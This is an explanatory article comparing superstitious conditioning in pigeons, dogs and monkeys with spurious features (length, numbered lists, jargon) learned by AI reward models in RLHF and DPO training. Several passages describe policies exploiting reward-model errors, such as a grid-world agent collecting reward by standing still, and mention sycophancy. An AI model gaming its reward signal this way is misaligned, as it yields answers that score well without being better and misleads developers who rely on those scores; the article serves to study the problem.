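# Spurious correlates in learned evaluators: animal conditioning and AI reward models

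## How animals and AI systems learn what to value

A learned evaluator is a part of an animal or an AI system that has learned from feedback to assign value to cues, acts or outputs. In a pigeon or a dog, the feedback is food, pain or illness, and the evaluator is a set of brain circuits. In the systems behind chatbots, the evaluator is often a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a numerical score. It is trained on comparisons in which people or other AI systems picked the better of two responses. Both kinds of evaluator can learn to value a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanied good outcomes during learning but does not make an outcome good.

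In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described an experiment in which hungry pigeons had five seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recount in *The "Superstition" Experiment* that nearly every bird settled into some stereotyped movement. One kept turning counter-clockwise, although this had no effect on the feeder.

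*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine example with two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. One is a plain sentence that mentions better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood, and the other puts the same three benefits in a numbered list. The models tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time on pairs like this. A preference for lists is not always a mistake, since lists are often easier to read and the reward models went against the majority of human judges on only about 15% of these pairs. Still, the numbering adds no information about exercise.

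### Cues, acts and outcomes

Psychologists divide this kind of learning into two types. In Pavlovian (or classical) learning, an animal learns that one event goes with another. Dogs salivate at food without any training. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov repeatedly paired the sound of a metronome with feeding until the dogs salivated at the metronome alone. Food is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that matters to the animal without training. The metronome is the conditioned stimulus (CS), an initially neutral cue that gains value or evokes a response after being paired with something significant. The dog does not have to do anything to get the food.

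In instrumental (or operant) learning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes that opened when the cat pulled a cord or pushed a pole. The cats took a long time to get out at first, but over repeated trials they made fewer useless movements and escaped faster. Thorndike generalised this finding as the law of effect, which holds that acts with satisfying consequences tend to recur and acts with unpleasant consequences become rarer.

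The two kinds of learning occur together in practice. If pressing a lever yields food only while a light is on, a rat learns to press when the light comes on, and the light itself becomes rewarding. A trainer can then use the light instead of food to teach the rat something else, such as turning around. Pavlov described a similar effect among cues. Once a conditioned stimulus was firmly established, he could pair a new stimulus with it, instead of with food, and obtain a new conditioned reflex.

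Learned value can also fade. If the metronome sounds repeatedly without food, the dog gradually stops salivating. If the lever stops yielding food, pressing falls back towards its earlier rate. Psychologists call this extinction. It is usually slower when the act was rewarded only some of the time. It does not fully erase the earlier learning, since an extinguished response can reappear after a rest.

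### Prediction error

Most theories of how a cue gains or loses value rely on prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected. The first time food follows the metronome, the dog doesn't expect it, so the error is large and positive and the metronome gains value. By the hundredth pairing, the dog expects the food and learns almost nothing from it. If the food then doesn't come, the error is negative and the metronome loses value. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the error as a teaching signal that raises or lowers the value of the preceding cue.

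Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, behave much as this account predicts. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, their activity rises when a reward is better than predicted, stays flat when the animal fully predicted it, and falls when it is worse. If a reward comes late, activity dips when it was due and rises when it arrives. Activity has less room to fall than to rise, because a neuron's firing rate cannot drop below zero. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes general agreement that these prediction errors drive learning, but acknowledges that how the brain computes them remains controversial.

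A prediction error measures how far off an expectation was, but it does not identify what caused the outcome. If food arrives while a pigeon is turning left near a wall under a bright lamp, the turn, the wall and the lamp might each seem to be the cause. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier cue, act or feature deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner equation, the best-known formal statement of error-driven learning in animals, contains one rule for sharing credit among cues that appear together.

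### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. A good answer is also hard to define with a formula, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed in response to that difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this method, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

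The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that the judge preferred. The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a small extra layer on top. That layer turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score r. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the labels:

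P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a wide lead gives a probability close to 1.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with real scores. The question is why leaves change colour in autumn. Answer A is long, with bold type and several paragraphs, and it invents an "autumn hormone". Answer B is short, plain and correct. A reward model called FsfairX scored A at −3.0312 and B at −3.0468. The difference is 0.0156, and σ(0.0156) is about 0.504, so the formula gives A about a 50.4% chance of being the preferred answer. A procedure that keeps only the higher-scoring answer will still keep A, the false one.

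Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability, so adding 100 to both would leave it at 0.504, and the minus signs do not mean that either answer is bad. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and not as an absolute measure. It recommends judging the model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration (whether its probabilities match how often people agree) and its downstream effects.

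Training adjusts the network to make the labels more probable under the formula, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the label has a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is one minus the probability of the label, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. This is effectively a prediction error, so pairs that the model already gets right with confidence teach it little, just as the hundredth feeding taught the dog little.

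The label records which response a judge preferred, but not whether the judge preferred it because it was true, because it was clear or because it looked thorough. The network has to find features that separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The formula also simplifies the judges, by assuming that every response has one underlying strength and that each judgement is a noisy measurement of it. Lambert points out that people's preferences can shift even while they label a long run of examples.

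### From scores to behaviour

The evaluator scores actions, but its scores have no effect until something acts on them. The policy is the model or animal that acts. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model that writes the responses.

In RLHF, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to the same prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest, leaving the policy unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones.

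DPO still has an implicit evaluator. Lambert explains that it fits a reward model in which the reward for a response depends on how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. The preference pairs may also come from an ordinary reward model, whose quirks can then also reach the policy. Shinoda and colleagues had reward models score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, took the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest as dispreferred, and trained language models on those pairs with DPO.

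Language models also learn from rewards that do not depend on a model of anyone's preferences. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. Preference training remains the usual method for qualities that are hard for a program to check, like tone and style.

### Reward models and value functions

Reinforcement learning often involves another evaluator, the value function, which predicts future reward. According to Lambert, the reward model evaluates a whole answer, while the value function estimates how much reward remains from a given point. Halfway through an answer, for example, the value function predicts the score the reward model will give the finished answer. If the actual score is higher than predicted, the algorithm makes the choices that led to it more probable, so this learning also uses prediction error. The reward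 model learns from labels that judges have already given, while the value function learns from the policy's own attempts, so its targets change as the policy changes.

Lambert quotes a passage that connects these terms to animals. It compares reward in reinforcement learning to the primary rewards that evolution has hard-wired, and value functions to conditioned rewards, which predict the primary ones. In this comparison, the metronome's value corresponds to the value function, and the food corresponds to the reward model. The second match is loose because food has value for a dog without training, but a reward model has to learn what to reward, much as the metronome had to gain its value. The reward model is then used to train another system, as food was used to train the dog. The closest parallel in the animal experiments is using a well-established metronome to condition a new cue.

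The metronome's value to the animal fades, though, if food stops following it. In basic RLHF, by contrast, the reward model finishes training before the policy starts learning, so a policy that exploits a mistake in the scores keeps collecting reward for it. Developers can gather new comparisons and train again (Meta's Llama 2 went through five rounds of RLHF), but they have to decide to do so.

The other correspondences are easier to set side by side.

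| In the animal | In the AI system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The US, such as food | The label on a preference pair, while the reward model learns | Food matters to the animal itself; a label records somebody else's judgement |
| The CS, such as the metronome | A feature of the text, such as a numbered list | An experimenter can present a metronome alone; a list always comes with content |
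| The learned value of the CS | The feature's effect on the score | The animal's value predicts an outcome; the score only ranks responses |
| An act, such as pressing a lever | A response that the policy writes | An animal's act can change its next situation; basic RLHF treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode |
| Prediction error | The gap between the label and the probability that the reward model gave it | The animal's error concerns how much reward came, and when; the reward model's concerns which response won |

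Animals and reward models also face different problems in credit assignment. Part of the difficulty for an animal is that food may arrive long after its cause. A reward model receives the whole response together with its label, so it does not face this delay, but it has difficulty separating features that occur together. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that length can go with comprehensiveness in the training data. When a label favours a long, comprehensive answer, it does not show which property was the reason for the preference.

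## What makes a learned cue spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, attribute such correlations to coincidence or to confounding by a third variable that affects both observed variables. A third problem is misdirected control, in which an animal values a cue correctly but responds to it with the wrong act. All three can produce behaviour that does nothing to bring about a reward, but they have different remedies.

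### Coincidence, confounding and misdirected control

In a coincidence, a cue or act occurs with an outcome a few times, but the outcome does not depend on it. Skinner's feeder ran on a clock, so a pigeon's turns could not have affected it. A learner with many features and few outcomes to learn from will often meet coincidences. Suppose a judge compares five pairs of answers, and 100 irrelevant features each fall at random on the winning or the losing side. Each feature has a 1 in 32 chance of landing on the winning side all five times, so about three of the 100 will look like perfect predictors. More data removes this kind of error, because after 20 pairs each feature's chance of a perfect record is about one in a million.

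Confounding produces a real correlation that will persist in the next thousand examples. In Bell and Wang's example, the tides and the brightness of the night vary together because the phase of the moon affects both, but changing the tide would not brighten the sky. In preference data, the hidden common cause can be the person giving the feedback. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine a population of medical experts and untrained users. The experts ask about niche topics, which lead to answers full of jargon, and they also tend to prefer such answers. A reward model trained on both groups' choices may then score jargon highly for readers who cannot follow it.

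In misdirected control, the fault lies in how value leads to action. Pigeons will peck at a lit disc that signals grain even when each peck cancels the grain. The light does predict food whenever the bird doesn't peck it, so it is not strictly a spurious correlate, and better information about it would not stop the pecking.

### Two formal definitions

A spurious feature can be defined by invariance. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal features fixed does not change human preferences.

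Conditional independence defines a spurious feature by averages in a body of data. For Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a feature φᵢ is spurious if it adds nothing to the expected reward once the prompt x and the other features are fixed:

E[R | x, all features] = E[R | x, all features except φᵢ]

R is the true reward, meaning how good the response really is. The average is over a chosen distribution of prompts and responses, so a feature can be spurious in one collection of text and relevant in another.

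A small example shows the two definitions agreeing. Suppose that answers differ only in whether they are correct and whether they use a numbered list, and that the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A collection of 100 answers looks like this:

| | With a numbered list | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 45 |

The average reward is 0.9 with a numbered list and 0.1 without, so numbering correlates strongly with reward. But numbering one of the five correct plain answers leaves its reward at 1, which satisfies invariance. Conditional independence also holds, because correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0 with or without numbering. Correctness fails both tests, as a cue that isn't spurious should.

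*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates why the phrase "all features except φᵢ" is essential, using a toy model of restaurant reviews. Suppose that "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Half of the reviews containing "delicious" are then negative, so the word alone doesn't predict whether a review is positive. The same is true of "wasn't". Yet changing either word reverses the meaning of the review. Looking for a simple correlation would miss both words, while conditioning on the rest of the sentence finds them.

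Lamparth and colleagues show that their definition matches strict invariance when the listed features fully determine the true reward. Otherwise the two can differ. If the analyst in the numbered-list example never measures correctness, numbering becomes informative again (0.9 against 0.1), although adding it to an answer still changes nothing. Averages can also hide an effect. If numbering adds a point for half of readers and subtracts a point for the other half, the average reward does not depend on it, even though every reader cares about it.

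It is similarly hard to test whether a trained model relies on a feature. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that if changing the feature never changes a model's output, the model must satisfy certain statistical independences, which depend on the causal structure behind the data. Fawkes (2023) shows in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that a model can satisfy these independences and still change its output when someone edits the feature. A more direct test uses a counterfactual pair, two responses edited to differ only in that feature.

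### Why preference data cannot settle the causal question

Without the ten answers that break the pattern in the table, every training pair would compare a correct, numbered answer with a wrong, plain one. If a reward model gives *a* points for correctness and *b* points for numbering, the two scores differ by *a* + *b*. A model with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 therefore gives the label a probability of 0.88, and so does a model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. More pairs of this kind can't distinguish the two models, but a pair with a correct, plain answer and a wrong, numbered one can. The model that rewards correctness gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88, while the model that rewards numbering gives it 0.12.

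Conditional independence also fails as a test for spuriousness when fixing one of two features fixes the other. Neither feature then adds anything to what the other predicts, so even correctness counts as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues avoid this by requiring that responses exist which differ in one feature and match in the rest.

Perfect correlation is unrealistic, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that strong correlation also harms reward models. They used answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined a true reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained reward models on datasets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. On new examples like the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On examples where the two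 qualities pulled in opposite directions, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The two qualities already had a correlation of 0.63 in the original dataset. Both contributed to the true reward, but correlation still made it harder for the models to learn how much each one counted.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions that are together sufficient, though not strictly necessary, for interpreting preference data causally. The recorded label must be the one the person would give to that pair of responses, nothing unobserved may influence both which texts people see and which they choose, and every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing. Ordinary data collection easily breaks these conditions, because people often write the prompts whose answers they judge.

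The same researchers tested an extreme case, using a dataset that paired helpfulness judgements with one type of prompt and harmlessness judgements with another. They trained three reward model designs on it, telling each model which objective applied. When they swapped the objectives between the prompt types, the accuracy of all three fell to just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even with varied prompts, the data cannot distinguish an irrelevant feature from a true cause if every annotator relies on that feature, as Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. Their proofs require either a known measure of the unwanted feature, such as length, or annotators who do not all share the same irrelevant tastes.

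### Errors in the labels, the evaluator and the policy

A reward model can give a bad answer a high score without having learned a spurious cue, because its labels may be wrong. Some of these mistakes are random. If judges press the wrong button one time in five, they choose the better answer only 80% of the time, but their mistakes do not favour numbered lists or any other feature. Noise can still make other errors worse. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that noisy preferences, irrelevant features and an incomplete view of the situation could each make a model more likely to learn the wrong reward.

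A judge who picks the longer answer because it is longer creates a different problem. Length caused the label, so a reward model that favours length has learned its labels correctly. Moya and colleagues face this problem because they accept that spurious features may influence annotators, and call them spurious because they should not determine what the system does after training. But they also assume invariance, meaning that changing these features leaves human preferences unchanged. The two statements are compatible only if "preferences" means the preferences the developer wants to satisfy, which may differ from what annotators choose.

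Annotators also differ in what they like. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis of two human preference datasets, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. A rule that always favoured neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant labels in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. Reward models trained on the two datasets could learn opposite preferences while each accurately reflected the judgments of its own annotators.

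An evaluator can learn the wrong feature even when the labels are right, and the error then lies in the evaluator. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses small grid worlds to study this. In one of them, an agent walks to a goal square carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in the training examples walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water coincides with success. A reward model can then learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal, even though every label is correct.

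A policy trained on that reward model can collect its reward by standing still anywhere. The policy has learned what it was rewarded for, and the mistake is in the score. Tien and colleagues observed the general pattern that optimising a wrongly learned reward drives the policy into situations unlike the reward model's training data, where predicted reward is high and true reward is low. A policy can also fail when the evaluator is sound, for instance by never finding the responses that the evaluator would score highly. The pigeon that loses its grain by pecking is closer to this case, since it acts badly on a sound valuation.

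### Three hard cases

A tone that always precedes food is spurious by the causal standard, because playing the tone would not produce food. Yet a dog that salivates at it has made no mistake. Bell and Wang similarly note that the brightness of the night sky does not cause the tides, but a model could use it to predict them fairly well. An evaluator that only has to predict an outcome can rely on a signal as safely as on a cause, as long as the signal stays reliable. The difference between a signal and a cause matters once something acts to produce the signal, as a dog would if it learned to set off the tone to get food.

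When developers train a policy on a reward model's scores, the policy can easily add length or numbering to its answers. A feature that was a good sign of quality in answers written without the reward model may therefore be a poor one in answers optimised for its scores.

Length is harder to classify because it often carries real information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that few answers are both complete and succinct, and suggest that the best length depends on the task, since summaries need to be more concise than creative writing. Lamparth and colleagues say length is partly informative because it reflects comprehensiveness, but also hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their definition would usually class it as relevant. Treating length as wholly spurious would discard the useful part, and penalising it can make a policy rely on other flawed features instead,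 an effect they call reward bias substitution.

Whether an evaluator should be invariant to length also depends on what else stays fixed. If the number of points covered stays the same, extra length is mostly padding and preferring it is a mistake, but a longer answer may be better if it can cover more points. Some features also can't be changed in isolation. As Lamparth and colleagues observe, a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks, so nobody can freely vary the number of exclamation marks while holding length constant.

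The numbered list of exercise benefits seems a simpler case, since the plain sentence contained the same three facts. If the goal is accuracy, the numbering is irrelevant, so any extra score for it is an error. If the goal is an answer that people can use quickly, and readers do find the benefits faster in a list, then the numbering makes the answer better and is not spurious. The same format could be useful in a recipe but out of place in a letter of condolence, so a reward model that has learned a flat bonus for lists would score the letter too high.

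### Relative to a goal and a range of situations

Machine learning researchers rarely apply the causal definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on it. About 44% objected to correlations that fail to generalise to new data, 36% to correlations irrelevant to the task, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to ones that a person would not use. Some papers gave several of these reasons. Each objection depends on a view of what the model is for. Researchers who object that a correlation fails to generalise must also specify the range of data it should hold in, because no correlation holds in every possible dataset and all of them would otherwise be spurious.

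Moya and colleagues created synthetic choices between hotels in which price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while lobby size, building age and number of employees merely correlated with quality. A language model trained on these preferences with DPO was 92% accurate on similar choices. Its accuracy fell to 74% when they suppressed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. According to their theory, preference training generally gives some weight to features that merely correlate with quality, but this does no harm as long as the correlations don't change.

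The researchers also built a goal into the test by deciding in advance that lobby size does not matter. A traveller who holds meetings in hotel lobbies would consider lobby size along with price. Eisenstein argues that any useful definition of spuriousness requires this kind of knowledge about the task. Judging a cue spurious relative to a goal is not arbitrary, because once someone has specified what the answers are for and where people will use them, an experiment can show whether adding a numbered list makes them better.

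## Superstitious behaviour: rewards that merely coincide with an act

In Skinner's 1948 experiment, a clock-run feeder gave pigeons food every 15 seconds, regardless of what they did. Skinner kept the birds at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in the cage for a few minutes a day. Six of the eight developed movements so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird circled, one kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, one tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been noticeable before the regular feeding began. A bird typically repeated its movement five or six times between feedings.

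### Skinner's feedback loop

Skinner argued that food strengthens whatever act it follows, whether or not the act produced the food. Suppose a bird happens to be turning when food arrives. It then turns more often, so the next delivery is more likely to coincide with a turn and strengthen the habit again. If turning grows from a tenth of the bird's time to half, the share of deliveries that coincide with a turn also grows from about a tenth to about half.

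Each unrewarded repetition slightly weakens the habit. A bird that turns five or six times in 15 seconds gets food immediately after one turn at most. At the same pace, it would turn 20 to 24 times between deliveries one minute apart. Short intervals also help because a pigeon's behaviour varies little just after eating, when it is still near the feeder, and varies more as time passes. The sooner the next delivery comes, the more likely the bird is to be repeating what it did last time. Skinner found intervals of 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although one bird kept up an established habit when he lengthened the interval to two minutes.

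Another bird, fed once a minute, at first jerked its head to the left, and over many hours this movement grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner switched the feeder off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hopping returned when he restarted the feeder. After the hopping was extinguished a second time and the feeder restarted, the bird developed a different habit, walking about the cage. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck.

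More experience does not necessarily correct this kind of mistake. Food would come just as often if the pigeon stood still, but a pigeon that keeps turning rarely finds that out. More data does help a reward model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, because the model cannot create further coincidences by acting on those it has learned. A policy that learns from its own attempts is more like the pigeon, because its habits affect the data it learns from.

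Skinner's account predicts that chance will give different birds different habits, that each bird's habit will be an act that food followed early on, and that acts that are already common will be more likely to become habits. His own report gives too little detail to test these predictions. Steele (2019) notes in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that Skinner's report omits the number of sessions and how closely each movement preceded food.

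### What pigeons do when food comes regularly

Staddon and Simmelhag kept much fuller records, with an observer pressing buttons to log each kind of behaviour. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds. Each bird settled into an orderly sequence. Soon after eating, it performed "interim activities", such as turning, flapping its wings or moving along the feeder wall, and these varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval it began a "terminal response", which usually continued until the food arrived. In all four birds this eventually became pecking, generally at the wall around the feeder.

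Food rarely followed the interim activities closely, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them. The origin of the pecking is even harder to explain with Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, the behaviour that most often coincided with food. The feedback loop should have strengthened this behaviour, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched to pecking between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session, so accidental rewards for pecking could not have started the habit.

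Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that when food comes at regular intervals, the passage of time becomes a signal for it, and that pigeons peck as feeding time approaches because pecking is how they eat. They acknowledged that this did not explain every case. They also thought Skinner had probably mixed terminal responses with interim activities. His hopping bird hopped faster as the minute went on, which fits a terminal response, but some of the other movements he described may have been interim activities.

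In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas reported nine experiments testing the competing explanations. In the first, four pigeons received free food every 15 seconds. Within two sessions, all four were bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side or bumping their breasts against the feeder wall, though none pecked it. Skinner had described most of these movements, but as separate habits of different birds.

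The researchers then gave particular acts an advantage by training two birds to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles. They lengthened the interval to 15 seconds, then delivered food regardless of what the birds did. Both trained acts declined rapidly, and the usual movements along the wall replaced them. The observer did not know which training each bird had received. In another experiment, four birds went 12 sessions without food and became almost motionless. When food returned, they resumed the usual wall movements, whereas Skinner's bird had switched to a new habit.

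Timberlake and Lucas also changed the consequences of the behaviour. Rewarding birds for staying near the feeder did not consistently increase the time they spent there. When the researchers withheld food from four new birds for being near the feeder, all four still developed the wall movements at first, though these later declined in three. Consequences therefore had some influence, but less than one would expect if accidental rewards had produced the behaviour.

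Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food evokes parts of a pigeon's normal search for food. When they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it, bobbing their heads towards the ground as pigeons do when looking for scattered grain. A comparison of species supports this view. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reports that ring-necked doves given free food behaved much like pigeons, but chickens mostly scratched and pecked at the floor, as wild fowl do when foraging. Accidental rewards alone would not explain why the behaviour resembled each species' usual way of searching for food.

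The similarity between the birds is not decisive, however, because waiting near the feeder had a real advantage. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) point out in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* that the feeder opened only briefly, so a bird standing close to it got food sooner and could eat more. This could explain why the birds gathered at the same wall, but not why they bobbed their heads and bumped against it.

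### Acts and cues with a history of reward

Accidental rewards may be better at preserving a habit than at starting one. Eldridge and colleagues tested this with three pigeons, using cameras to track each bird's head. When food came every 15 seconds regardless of what the birds did, all three moved back and forth near the feeder. The researchers then made food depend on an arbitrary act that no bird had done before, raising its head into an invisible sphere three centimetres across near the back of the chamber. Once the birds had learned to do this, the researchers resumed the free food.

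The arbitrary act partly survived. After 20 to 33 sessions of free food, the birds tended to move towards the sphere just after eating and then return to the feeder before the next delivery. Two of them did so consistently. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that food kept the whole sequence going, even though it closely followed only the last part. The results show that past rewards can shape behaviour under free food, which would not be expected if the behaviour were purely instinctive. But the experiment had no comparison birds that learned the act and then went straight to extinction, so it is hard to tell whether free food strengthened the act or an old habit was slowly fading.

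Experiments with key pecking raise the same problem. In some of them, pigeons earned food for just three pecks at a key, then kept pecking when food came regardless of what they did. In one replication, food rarely if ever arrived at the exact moment of a peck, so any accidental rewards that maintained the pecking must have worked across a delay. Pecking is also a special case because a lit key that regularly precedes food can evoke pecks even when pecking is not rewarded. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that in many experiments pecking fell, often almost to zero, when free food replaced earned food, even when the intervals between feedings stayed the same.

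*Predictable Peckers*, a letter in the psychology magazine Observer, gives a more general reason to doubt that coincidence with a reward is enough to make an animal repeat an act. Experimenters can keep every pairing of the act and the reward but add free rewards until food is equally likely with or without the act. The animals then do not reliably perform it. This suggests that animals respond to contingency (how much more likely the outcome is with the act than without it) as well as contiguity (closeness in time).

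Coincidence can also give value to cues. In a 1957 experiment, Morse and Skinner trained a pigeon to peck an orange disc for food, as described by Cuellar (1972), who repeated the experiment in *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*. They found that an incidental stimulus could come to control the pecking merely because it had been present when food arrived. Morse and Skinner called this a "positive sensory superstition" (reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*, 2024). In another excerpt from the Foundation, they describe the opposite case, in which food happens to be scarce while the stimulus is present and the bird pecks less in its presence.

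The stimulus has no planned connection with food in this design, but the design doesn't show how the stimulus affects the bird. It might signal that pecking is worthwhile, or it might evoke pecking directly because it has been paired with food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise the second possibility as an objection to the accidental-reward explanation. For a learned evaluator, though, the error is similar in both cases, because the stimulus gained its influence by coincidence.

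### Superstition in human experiments

People do not readily develop superstitious habits in the laboratory. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a 1987 experiment in which the psychologist Koichi Ono gave 20 undergraduates three levers they could operate. Rewards came at fixed or variable intervals of 30 or 60 seconds, whatever the students did, and only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Ono recorded the students' actions, so the result does not depend on what they said they believed.

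Useless acts appear more readily alongside useful ones. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also describe an experiment by Catania and Cutts in which presses on one button sometimes earned a reward and presses on another never did. Most people pressed both. The useless presses disappeared when the experimenters added a changeover delay, which prevents a reward from arriving just after someone switches buttons. This is better evidence for accidental reward than persistent pressing alone, because the delay separated useless presses from the next reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that adding the delay may have affected behaviour in other ways.

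Other studies measure belief. In two experiments, Aeschleman and colleagues asked some people to keep the word "good" on a screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing, although nothing either group did had any effect. In both experiments, the people who rarely or never saw "bad" were more confident than the others that they had found a method of control. This mistake is understandable because a method for preventing something seems to work whenever the thing doesn't happen. But people can invent a theory and act on it after very few coincidences, so their confidence does not show that accidental rewards strengthened any particular act.

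### Which act earned the reward?

*Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) replicated a 1978 experiment by Peter Killeen to examine whether pigeons naturally assume that their own acts cause whatever follows. Six pigeons pecked a blue key until something happened, either because of a peck or independently of it. Each bird then chose between two side keys. The first was correct if the bird's peck had caused the event, and the second if it had not. A pigeon that naturally assumed its acts caused whatever followed should wrongly choose the first side key when the event was independent of its peck.

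The pigeons judged fairly accurately whether their own peck had caused an event when the event was the blue light going off, less well when it was a three-second blackout, and close to chance when it was food. Accuracy may have been lower after food because food disrupts the memory of what came before it, or simply because the bird turns away from the keys to eat. The errors did not generally favour the bird's own peck as the cause, since all six birds preferred the right-hand key, which was the "I caused it" answer for only half of them.

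An animal can also credit the wrong act when another of its acts earned the reward. Besides the law of effect, Thorndike described a spread of effect, in which a reward also strengthens acts close to the one that earned it, including some that come afterwards. Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, studied this in six macaques that chose among three images, each with its own changing chance of reward. The researchers then removed parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes, from three of the monkeys.

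After surgery, these monkeys could still learn which image was best at the start of a session. They struggled when the best image changed halfway through, but not because they clung to the old one; they switched between images 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before surgery. Walton and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each combination of a recent choice and a recent reward influenced the next choice. Before surgery, all the monkeys mainly credited a reward to the choice that had earned it, with a small amount of credit spreading to neighbouring choices. The lesions greatly weakened the link between a reward and the choice that had earned it, but left the spread of credit intact.

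Suppose a reward gives 1 unit of credit to a monkey's latest choice, 0.7 to the one before, 0.49 to the one before that, and so on. The monkey picks image A four times without reward, then picks B and is rewarded. B receives 1 unit, but the four earlier choices of A receive a total of about 1.77. The reward for choosing B therefore strengthens A more than B. The lesioned monkeys behaved in roughly this way. After a long run of A, they were more likely to return to A if a choice of B was rewarded than if it was not.

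The same rule works well when an animal keeps repeating a choice, because most of the neighbouring choices are then the right one. This may explain why the monkeys could still learn at the start of a session. The experiment had only three animals in each group, too few to estimate the damage precisely, but it suggests that learning from closeness in time can operate separately from learning which choice earned a reward. The experiment differs from Skinner's because each reward still depended on a choice.

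*Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, a 2022 review, locates the critical area more precisely, at the outer edge of the orbitofrontal cortex in a region called 47/12o. When researchers damage this area or disrupt it with ultrasound, monkeys tend to repeat choices they made while rewards were generally plentiful, even if those choices did not earn the rewards. Chau, Sallet and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning*, found signals in the macaque amygdala that reflected irrelevant rewards.

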